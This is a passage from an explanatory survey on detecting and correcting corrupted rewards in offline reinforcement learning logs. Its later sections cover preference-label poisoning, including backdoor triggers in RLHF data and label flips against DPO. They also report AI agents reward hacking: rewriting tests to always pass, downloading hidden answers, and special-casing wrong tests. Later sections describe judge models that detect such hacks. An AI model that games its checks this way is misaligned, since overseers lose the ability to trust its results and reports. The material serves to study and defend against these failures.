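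The same idea works when no particular part of the log is under suspicion. Suppose 100,000 records cover 100 state-action pairs, and one pair has 100 records, all false. A random audit of 300 records misses all of them 74 percent of the time, while checking three records from every pair is certain to find one. If only half of that pair's records are false, three checks find one 88 percent of the time. Sampling every pair equally has no advantage when errors are scattered evenly over the log, and the results don't give a simple limit on the overall error rate, so it makes sense to keep part of the audit random.

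*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on which states to check. The study started with logs that had no rewards and allowed the researchers to obtain correct rewards for a limited number of states. The most useful rewards were those along the best routes and those that helped the agent return to a good route after a mistake. Choosing states uniformly sometimes worked surprisingly well, because states that the behaviour policy rarely visited could be very important. The more accurate selection methods tested policies against the true reward, which isn't possible here.

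Another approach is to look for records on which a conclusion depends. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020), Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues measured how much removing a single record would change the estimated value of a treatment policy. They applied this to 6,863 records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, and showed a doctor the six records whose removal would change the estimate by more than 5 percent.

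One of the six records had an influence of 29 percent. It showed a sudden, untreated drop in blood pressure in a patient who was otherwise alert and stable. The doctor judged the drop a measurement error or a brief, harmless episode. Rewards in this dataset were calculated from blood pressure, so a false reading would have corrupted a reward as well as a state. When Gottesman and colleagues replaced the reading with the last normal one, the record was no longer influential. A random audit of 300 records would have had about a 4 percent chance of including it.

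Genuine records with few neighbours can also have high influence, so high influence is not evidence of corruption. The ranking also depends on the estimation method. Removing one of a thousand identical shower readings changes almost nothing, so each would look unimportant. To detect that kind of fault, an analyst would have to remove all the records from a room, sensor or time period together.

### How many verified rewards are enough

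Research on bandits gives a rough idea of how many checks a learner needs when the attacker can alter everything else. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, describe a learner that verifies every reward until it is nearly certain which action is best, then keeps choosing that action and ignores all later rewards. Over T rounds, it needs on the order of

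log T / Δ²

verified rewards for each inferior action, where Δ is how much worse that action is. This restores the usual performance on clean data whatever the attacker does, and no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer. A gap of 0.1 takes 25 times as many checks as a gap of 0.5.

If the number of checks is fixed at B in advance and the attack is unlimited, full recovery is impossible. With K actions, the worst-case loss per round is at least of order √(K/B), so halving it takes four times as many checks. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, found a similar threshold for groups of learners. When corruption grows in proportion to the data, the learners can't learn without verified rewards, but about K · log T / Δ² verified rewards are enough for the whole group. This estimate omits constants and the number of learners,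 which appears inside the logarithm.

These learners decide which action to try next, but an auditor of a log can check only the actions already in it. If an action has four records, the auditor can check it at most four times, regardless of the budget. Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work.

Narrower tasks can need fewer checks. *Certified Computation from Unreliable Datasets* (2017) shows that correcting a sum to an accuracy of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² checks of valid records. This count excludes checks that find invalid records, because removing those records improves the data. *A Data Prism* (2017) considers many reviewers, only some of them reliable, who each assess a random subset of items. The number of verified items needed to recover most of the correct answers depends on the share of reliable reviewers and the desired accuracy, but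 not on the total number of items. This could suit a log whose rewards come from a large pool of annotators, but not one whose rewards come from a single sensor.

### Why off-policy evaluation cannot settle the dispute

Suppose one analyst trains a policy on the original log and another trains one on a cleaned version, and they disagree about which is better. The obvious test is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would perform from data that a different policy collected. A common version, weighted importance sampling, estimates the policy's value as

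Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

where Gᵢ is the total reward of episode i, and ρᵢ is how much more likely the new policy was to produce that episode's actions than the policy that generated the log.

The rewards in G are the disputed ones. In the bandit example, the estimated values from the original log are 0.75 for arm 1 and 0.50 for arm 2. If the second analyst changes 500 of arm 1's ones back to zeros, the estimate for arm 1 falls to 0.25. Each policy therefore scores higher than the other on the version of the log it was learned from. In the three-room house, going to the shower and staying there is worth 10 under the logged rewards, and going to the kitchen and staying there is worth 9, although the shower's true value is 0. A more accurate estimator would only reproduce these figures more precisely.

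Off-policy evaluation can also be very sensitive to small changes in the data. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, 2024) altered 3 to 5 percent of the records and caused errors of more than 340 percent in a simulated HIV-treatment task and 100 percent in Mountain Car. These experiments changed only states, but the attack method can also alter rewards. Weighted importance sampling was usually among the more robust evaluation methods. In the HIV task its error was at most 0.1 percent, while a method based on Bellman residuals was off by several hundred percent. In Mountain Car, however, weighted importance sampling was off by 100 percent and the Bellman-residual method by less than 0.1 percent.

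Some estimators, such as the median-of-means version that Zhu and colleagues propose, limit the effect of extreme rewards but not of a constant fault. To decide between two policies, it is more useful to verify the rewards in states where they choose different actions.

### What to do with a flagged reward

An analyst can remove a flagged record, give it less weight, replace its reward with a prediction, or treat the reward as missing. Each option can introduce bias. Suppose an action has 100 records, 20 with a reward of 1 and 80 with a reward of 0, and a detector flags ten of the records with a reward of 1. If the flags are wrong, the true average is 0.20. If they are right and the ten true rewards are 0, the true average is 0.10. Removing the ten records gives an average of about 0.11, which is much too low in the first case and slightly too high in the second.

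| Response | Resulting average | Error if the flags are wrong | Error if the flags are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rewards | 0.20 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Remove the records | 0.11 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Give them half weight | 0.16 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Replace with the average of the rest | 0.11 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Treat as missing and fill in 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

Giving flagged records half weight is a compromise that never gives exactly the right result but is never far off. Removing a record also discards its state and action. In tests with corrupted states, ADG often did better by repairing records than by deleting them. Replacing the rewards gives the same average as removal here, but the learner still counts 100 records instead of 90, so a penalty based on the number of records will be slightly too small.

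Relabelling works best when correct rewards remain for similar records. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates a reward function from labelled records and uses it to label the rest. If an analyst flags every shower record, such a model can learn only from the kitchen and hallway records, and it might well predict a reward between 0.1 and 0.9 for the shower, when the true reward is 0.

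*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that filling in the lowest possible reward often worked better than learning a reward model. If a share f of an action's records keep their rewards and the rest get 0, the action's average reward falls from r to f · r. The order of the actions doesn't change when f is the same for all of them, but flags are seldom spread so evenly. If a detector flags 60 percent of the records for an action worth 1 and 10 percent for an action worth 0.5, their averages become 0.40 and 0.45, and the learner prefers the worse action.

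Yu and colleagues reduce this bias by giving more weight to unlabelled records with high estimated values, but those estimates would be doubtful in a corrupted log. Their method also requires 0 to be the lowest reward. In the intensive-care data, where rewards ran from −1 to 0, filling in 0 would give every flagged record the highest possible reward.

A sensible precaution is to keep the original rewards and train a policy under each possible response to the flags. If the policies all choose the same actions, the choice of response hardly matters. If they differ, the analyst knows which flags to check first.

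### Adding a short phase of new interaction

New data can settle some disputes even if some of it is corrupt. In the bandit example of Zhang and colleagues, an online learner can pull arm 1 again. If an attacker can alter the rewards from five of 100 new pulls, the average will usually still show whether the arm's mean reward is 0.25 or 0.75. An attacker who can alter 25 of them could bring the average to about 0.50 in either case.

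*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* tests learners that train on a corrupted log and then continue with corrupted new data. The researchers corrupted 30 percent of the logged rewards and 50 percent of the new ones, replacing them with random numbers between −30 and 30. The new phase lasted a million steps, so it was not short by the standards of a physical robot. The table shows scores before and after it, starting from Robust IQL:

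| Task | Before | Continue Robust IQL | Add a second policy | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 43.6 | 49.7 | 67.1 | 73.6 |
| Walker2d | 81.8 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 100.5 |
| Hopper | 72.9 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 100.6 |

Simply continuing to train helped little on average and lowered the score on Hopper. The paper's explanation is that corrupted data leave the policy with a small chance of taking many bad actions. This does little harm when the policy always takes its most likely action, as in offline tests, but it wastes time when the policy has to explore. The method that adds a second policy freezes the old one, trains a new one beside it, and usually picks whichever policy's suggested action has the higher estimated value. RPEX adds a term based on

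(Q − V) / π(a | s)

to this choice, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The term is strongly negative for actions that are both rare and worse than average, so the agent seldom tries them.

In these experiments the agent acted in an uncorrupted environment, and the false rewards appeared only when the program stored the new data. The false rewards were also random, so the better action still had the higher average reward. Collecting new data would not expose a constant fault like the shower's unless someone checked the sensor.

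## Preference labels and language-model transcripts

Most of the logs discussed so far come from simulated robots and games, with a numerical reward at every step. Developers train language models on two other kinds of log. One holds human judgements about which of two responses is better, and the other holds transcripts of agents, each with a score from an automatic grader. A wrong preference label is hard to spot because it contains so little information. A transcript records what the agent did to get its score, so if the agent cheated, the transcript may show it directly.

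### How comparisons become rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A program then fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a score R. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and an option that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The reward model can then supply rewards to any learner, including an offline one.

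Suppose A's true reward is 2 higher than B's, and people compare them 100 times. About 88 labels favour A and 12 favour B, which gives a fitted lead of ln(88/12) ≈ 2. If a random 10 percent of the labels flip, about 80 favour A and the fitted lead shrinks to 1.4, but A still scores higher. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can put B ahead by changing 39 of A's, leaving 49 labels for A and 51 for B. Those 39 labels are 0.39 percent of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons.

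A preference label records which response is preferred but not by how much, so a range check can't detect a flipped one. An honest label for the less popular response looks exactly like a flipped label, and if each pair has only one label, there is no majority to compare it with. Training a reward model on flipped labels also spreads the error to other responses, because the model gives similar scores to similar text.

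Researchers were already studying attacks on preference data in 2023. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data so that a trigger word in the prompt reversed the reward model's preferences. Wang, Wu and colleagues described another attack in *RLHFPoison*.

### Guarantees for partly corrupted preferences

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, combine preference learning with the robust offline algorithms described earlier. Their attacker inspects a log of paired trajectories and alters up to a fraction ε of the pairs, changing the labels, the trajectories' features or both. The general method has three steps:

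1. Fit a reward model to the share 1 − ε of pairs that it explains best, and ignore the rest.
2. Collect all the reward models that are about as plausible as the fitted one.
3. Use a corruption-robust offline algorithm to find a policy that does well even under the least favourable of these models.

The first step alternates between keeping the pairs whose labels are most likely under the current model and refitting the model to those pairs. It stops when the fit barely improves. The second step is unnecessary if the log covers everything well.

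The ignored pairs are not a reliable list of flipped labels. In the example with 88 labels for A and 12 for B, all honest, setting ε to 10 percent would make the method ignore ten of the 12 labels for B and raise the fitted lead from 2 to ln(88/2), or 3.8. The guarantees allow for such errors, but an analyst looking for tampering would have ten false alarms.

How much true reward the learned policy can lose depends on what the log covers. The table gives only the part of each bound that depends on ε, without the factors for episode length and number of features:

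| Coverage | Growth with ε | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction of the feature space | ε · exp(√ln(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| A target policy, by a much weaker condition | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| A target policy, by a different coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first bound is nearly proportional to ε, as Mandal and colleagues describe it, only when ε is tiny. When ε is 1 percent, the factor under full coverage is hardly better than √ε.

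The second guarantee is also impractical to compute, because it requires running the robust offline algorithm repeatedly, as a black box, with slightly different rewards. With ten features, ten steps per episode and ε at 1 percent, the formula gives about three trillion runs, ignoring constant factors. The third guarantee uses a new offline algorithm that also returns how its result would change with the rewards, so it needs far fewer runs. All three guarantees assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and the fitting step needs a value for ε.

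### How many flips it takes to change a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, ask how many labels an attacker must flip to make DPO produce a target policy. They study simple policies in which a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features.

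Each comparison pulls the policy towards the preferred response. If the current policy implies a probability p for the recorded label, the strength of the pull is β(1 − p), where β is a setting of the algorithm. Flipping the label reverses the pull and changes its strength to βp, so the total change is β(1 − p) + βp = β, whatever the current policy. A flipped label therefore has a fixed effect, whereas an attacker can set a numerical reward to any value.

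To succeed, the attacker needs a set of flips that together cancel the clean data's pull away from the target policy. Call the strength of that pull g. The features of two responses can differ by at most 2 in this model, so one flip changes the pull by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least

g / (2β)

flips. Suppose an attacker wants the 100 comparisons above to have no effect, so that the policy stays where training began. At that point p is one half for every label, and the clean data pull towards A with strength (88 − 12) · β/2 = 38β. If the responses' features differ by 1, each flip removes β, so the attack takes 38 flips. The bound gives only 19 because it allows for a larger difference. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, both numbers are ten times as large.

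The bound is a minimum, and an attacker may need to flip many more labels. Some targets can't be reached with any number of flips, because no combination of the available comparisons produces the required change. Determining whether such a combination exists is computationally hard in general. In experiments with synthetic data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the attack's success depended heavily on how the features of the available comparisons were arranged. For more general policies, including neural networks, the effect of a flip depends on the current policy, so the simple calculation no longer applies.

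### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model can also give a wrong reward because small changes in wording mislead it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for signs of this inside the network. The experimenters started with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly, then disturbed them until the ranking reversed, although a person would still have preferred the same response. They used three disturbances:

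- paraphrasing both responses
- adding a warning to the better response and a reassurance to the worse one
- adding a trigger word to the prompt, which they tested on a backdoored model whose training data included 10 percent poisoned examples

The method for detecting disturbances used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the reward model's internal activity into a long list of features, few of them active at once. For each pair of responses, the method calculated how much the two differed on every feature. Small classifiers then learned from labelled examples to separate disturbed pairs from clean ones. There was a separate classifier for each type of disturbance and dataset, trained on 70 percent of the examples and tested on the rest.

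The table compares this with a classifier that used the raw internal activity. The ranges cover four reward models. The first dataset is about harmless responses and the second is about truthful ones.

| Disturbance | Anthropic HH, raw | Anthropic HH, sparse features | TruthfulQA, raw | TruthfulQA, sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 51–56% | 92–95% | 68–82% | 79–96% |
| Added phrases | 69–79% | 94–98% | 97–98% | 99–100% |
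| Trigger word (one model) | 54% | 93% | 89% | 99% |

The experimenters also trained a correction to the reward model's scores. It restored the right ranking for 81 to 100 percent of the pairs with added phrases but only 21 to 82 percent of the paraphrased pairs.

This method detects disturbed text but not flipped labels, because both responses in a mislabelled pair can be ordinary, and their features would then not reveal the error. The method would be more useful for a log whose rewards came from a reward model, if the analyst suspected that some responses contained wording designed to mislead that model. The analyst would still need examples of such wording to train the classifier.

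### What a transcript adds to the reward

An agent's transcript may include its instructions, its reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. These details can help identify corrupted rewards, as in a small task built for *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). A language model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that holds its answer and the file that tests it. It gets a reward of 1 if the test passes, whether it found the right expression or rewrote the test to pass every time. The true reward is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

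The reward alone does not distinguish these cases, but one transcript contains the edit to the test. As with decoupled feedback, the evidence comes from a source the tampering did not affect, as long as the agent cannot alter its own transcript.

Sometimes an agent cheats and its finished work still looks right. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, describe an agent that was supposed to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. Instead, it found the hidden answers online, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. The submission passed all ten tests, and nothing in the submitted file showed where the answers came from, so the download was the only sign of cheating.

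A transcript can also show cheating that did not affect the reward. In another of their examples, an agent edited a stored build file, but the edit never reached the grader. An analyst looking for misconduct would want to flag the edit, but one looking for corrupted rewards needs to know whether the cheating earned the score. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests this directly, counting a response as a hack if it earns the reward with the loophole in place and fails once the experimenters remove the loophole. An analyst who can rerun the grader without the loophole gets a corrected reward as well as a flag.

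### Judging transcripts singly and in groups

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers use language models as judges. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) compares judging one transcript at a time with judging several together. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them without a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them.

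The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45 percent on single transcripts and 63 percent in the group setting. This rate is a macro F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms and averages the results for hacked and clean transcripts, so it is not the share of hacks caught. On a set with TRACE's proportions, random guessing would score about 50 percent. A judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45 percent if it caught about one hack in eight, and 63 percent if it caught about one in three.

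When Claude Opus 4.5 judged transcripts one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it saw ten at a time. A judge that sees only one transcript may mistake a test that always passes for careless programming. If it also sees honest transcripts, it can compare that test with real ones.

Comparing transcripts within a group works best when most of them are clean. When Deshpande and colleagues raised the share of clean transcripts from 25 to 90 percent, every judge got better at identifying the type of hack. Residual checks depend on the same condition. An analyst would most need help with a log from an agent that has learned to cheat almost every time, but comparison would help least there because most of the group would be hacks.

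Judges did well on mechanical hacks, such as altered tests, and much worse on hacks that depend on the purpose of the task, such as using leaked information. They also often missed hacks when the user accepted the result or the agent openly mentioned a shortcut.

### How far the scores carry over

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six cheaper language models as judges on 5,021 responses and transcripts from six public datasets. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning that a randomly chosen hack received a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean example about 96 percent of the time. Four of the five judges tested on all six datasets were less accurate on TRACE and MALT, the two with long transcripts of agents using tools:

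| Judge | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The datasets also differ in their tasks, labels and types of hack, so length and tool use may not explain the whole drop.

These results are better than the TRACE paper would suggest. Qwen 3.5 Flash's overall figure means that it judged at least 64 percent of the TRACE transcripts correctly when given them one at a time, even if it made no mistakes on MALT. The two studies gave their judges different instructions, which could explain much of the difference. An analyst should therefore test a judge with the exact instructions it will use on the log.

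When a judge is trained on labelled hacks, testing it on new examples from the same datasets can overstate how well it detects hacks elsewhere. Quan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new examples from its training datasets. When they left one dataset out of training and tested on that, the average AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.859 for the untrained model. On one left-out dataset, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729.

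### Reasoning, actions and the grader's own records

An agent that writes "I will make the test always pass" is easy to catch. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, measured how much judges depend on such remarks. They collected 3,632 transcripts in which an agent passed a task's tests by cheating, and compared them with 2,352 honest ones. GPT-5.4 judged three versions of each hack:

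| Version of the transcript | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Mentions of hacking rewritten | 0.95 | 62% |
| Agent's comments removed | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUROC barely changes, but the share of hacks caught falls by almost half. The figures for complete transcripts are also probably too high. The experimenters had told the agents to look for ways to cheat, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that the agents' reasoning still refers to this instruction. A judge could rely on those references, which the honest transcripts do not contain.

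In the *RH-Detect* experiments, removing the agent's reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 but raised Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.779 to 0.849. Given only the reasoning, Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.645. The actions therefore contain most of the evidence, and a weak judge may do better without the reasoning.

A transcript may omit evidence such as which files the grader read, what permissions the agent had or where the final score came from. BenchShield records these facts while the agent is working. In 144 test runs, it reached a verdict on 126 and was right on 121 of those, or 96 percent. A language model given only the task, transcript and score was right 36 percent of the time.

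That gap would probably be much smaller on an ordinary log, because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks for which a verdict required evidence from the run itself. The 96 percent also excludes the 18 runs on which BenchShield gave no verdict, and counting those as failures lowers its accuracy to 84 percent. An analyst with an old log cannot record what the grader did after the fact, so the result is mainly a reason for engineers to save such records from the start.

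### When the filter trusts the reward

Developers often have a strong model produce transcripts, keep those with a high reward and train another model to imitate them. This removes honest failures but keeps every successful reward hack. If the strong model solves 10 percent of its tasks honestly and gets a high reward by cheating on another 5 percent, a third of the kept transcripts are hacks.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect with a much smaller share of hacks. They collected about 16,000 attempts at their number task from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, of which about 1.2 percent were hacks. They trained language models to imitate these transcripts, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the models could still edit the test.

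Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat. After it, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, cheated in more than 96 percent of cases in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated, and some smaller models stayed below 20 percent. In a separate test with 2,000 transcripts, cheating began sooner when Khalifa and colleagues raised the share of hacks from 5 to 10 and 20 percent. A small share of corrupted records can therefore do disproportionate harm if later training rewards the same behaviour.

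A judge could remove many of these transcripts. About 187 of the 15,599 transcripts are hacks, so a judge that caught 82 percent of hacks at a 5 percent false-alarm rate would leave 33 hacks, or 0.2 percent of the remaining data. It would also discard about 770 honest transcripts, five for every hack it caught, because hacks are so rare. The experiments did not test whether 0.2 percent is low enough. In this task, the developers could remove every hack by checking the arithmetic.

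### A reward hacker trained on correct labels

Even a perfect filter may not be enough. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case that returned the wrong answer. The experimenters told it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28 percent of the time.

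They then sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained one copy of the model on these with the original instruction still attached and another with the instruction removed. The copy trained with the instruction cheated less after training, but the one trained without it cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every answer it had learned from was honest.

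The increase in cheating likely came from the reasoning that preceded the answers. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32 percent included a stated intention to pass them. With the instruction removed, the model learned to reason about passing tests without being asked. The same data also increased cheating in GPT-4o. It reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, but training with the instruction included reduced it more.

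One reader of the post suspected that the filter had missed some hacks. The experimenter replied that she had found and removed two or three that the automatic judge had missed, and that the effect had first appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader argued that the result was not very surprising, because answers written under an instruction carry traces of it, and training on them without the instruction teaches the model to behave as if it were there. Others suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the proposed cause directly. The experimenter agreed, but the post does not include that test.

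The evidence is limited to a small dataset and one type of coding task, and according to the post, this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn the wrong behaviour from a log with no false rewards, because a model that imitates transcripts learns from everything in them. The survival-instinct experiments led to a similar warning, that correcting the rewards does not remove a bias in the logged behaviour.

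*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a later paper from the perfect-labels team, uses the same mechanism to reduce cheating. The model generates answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, and is then trained on those answers as if the instructions had permitted it. This made models less likely to learn to special-case incorrect tests or overwrite the program that grades them, even though the training signal still rewarded such behaviour.
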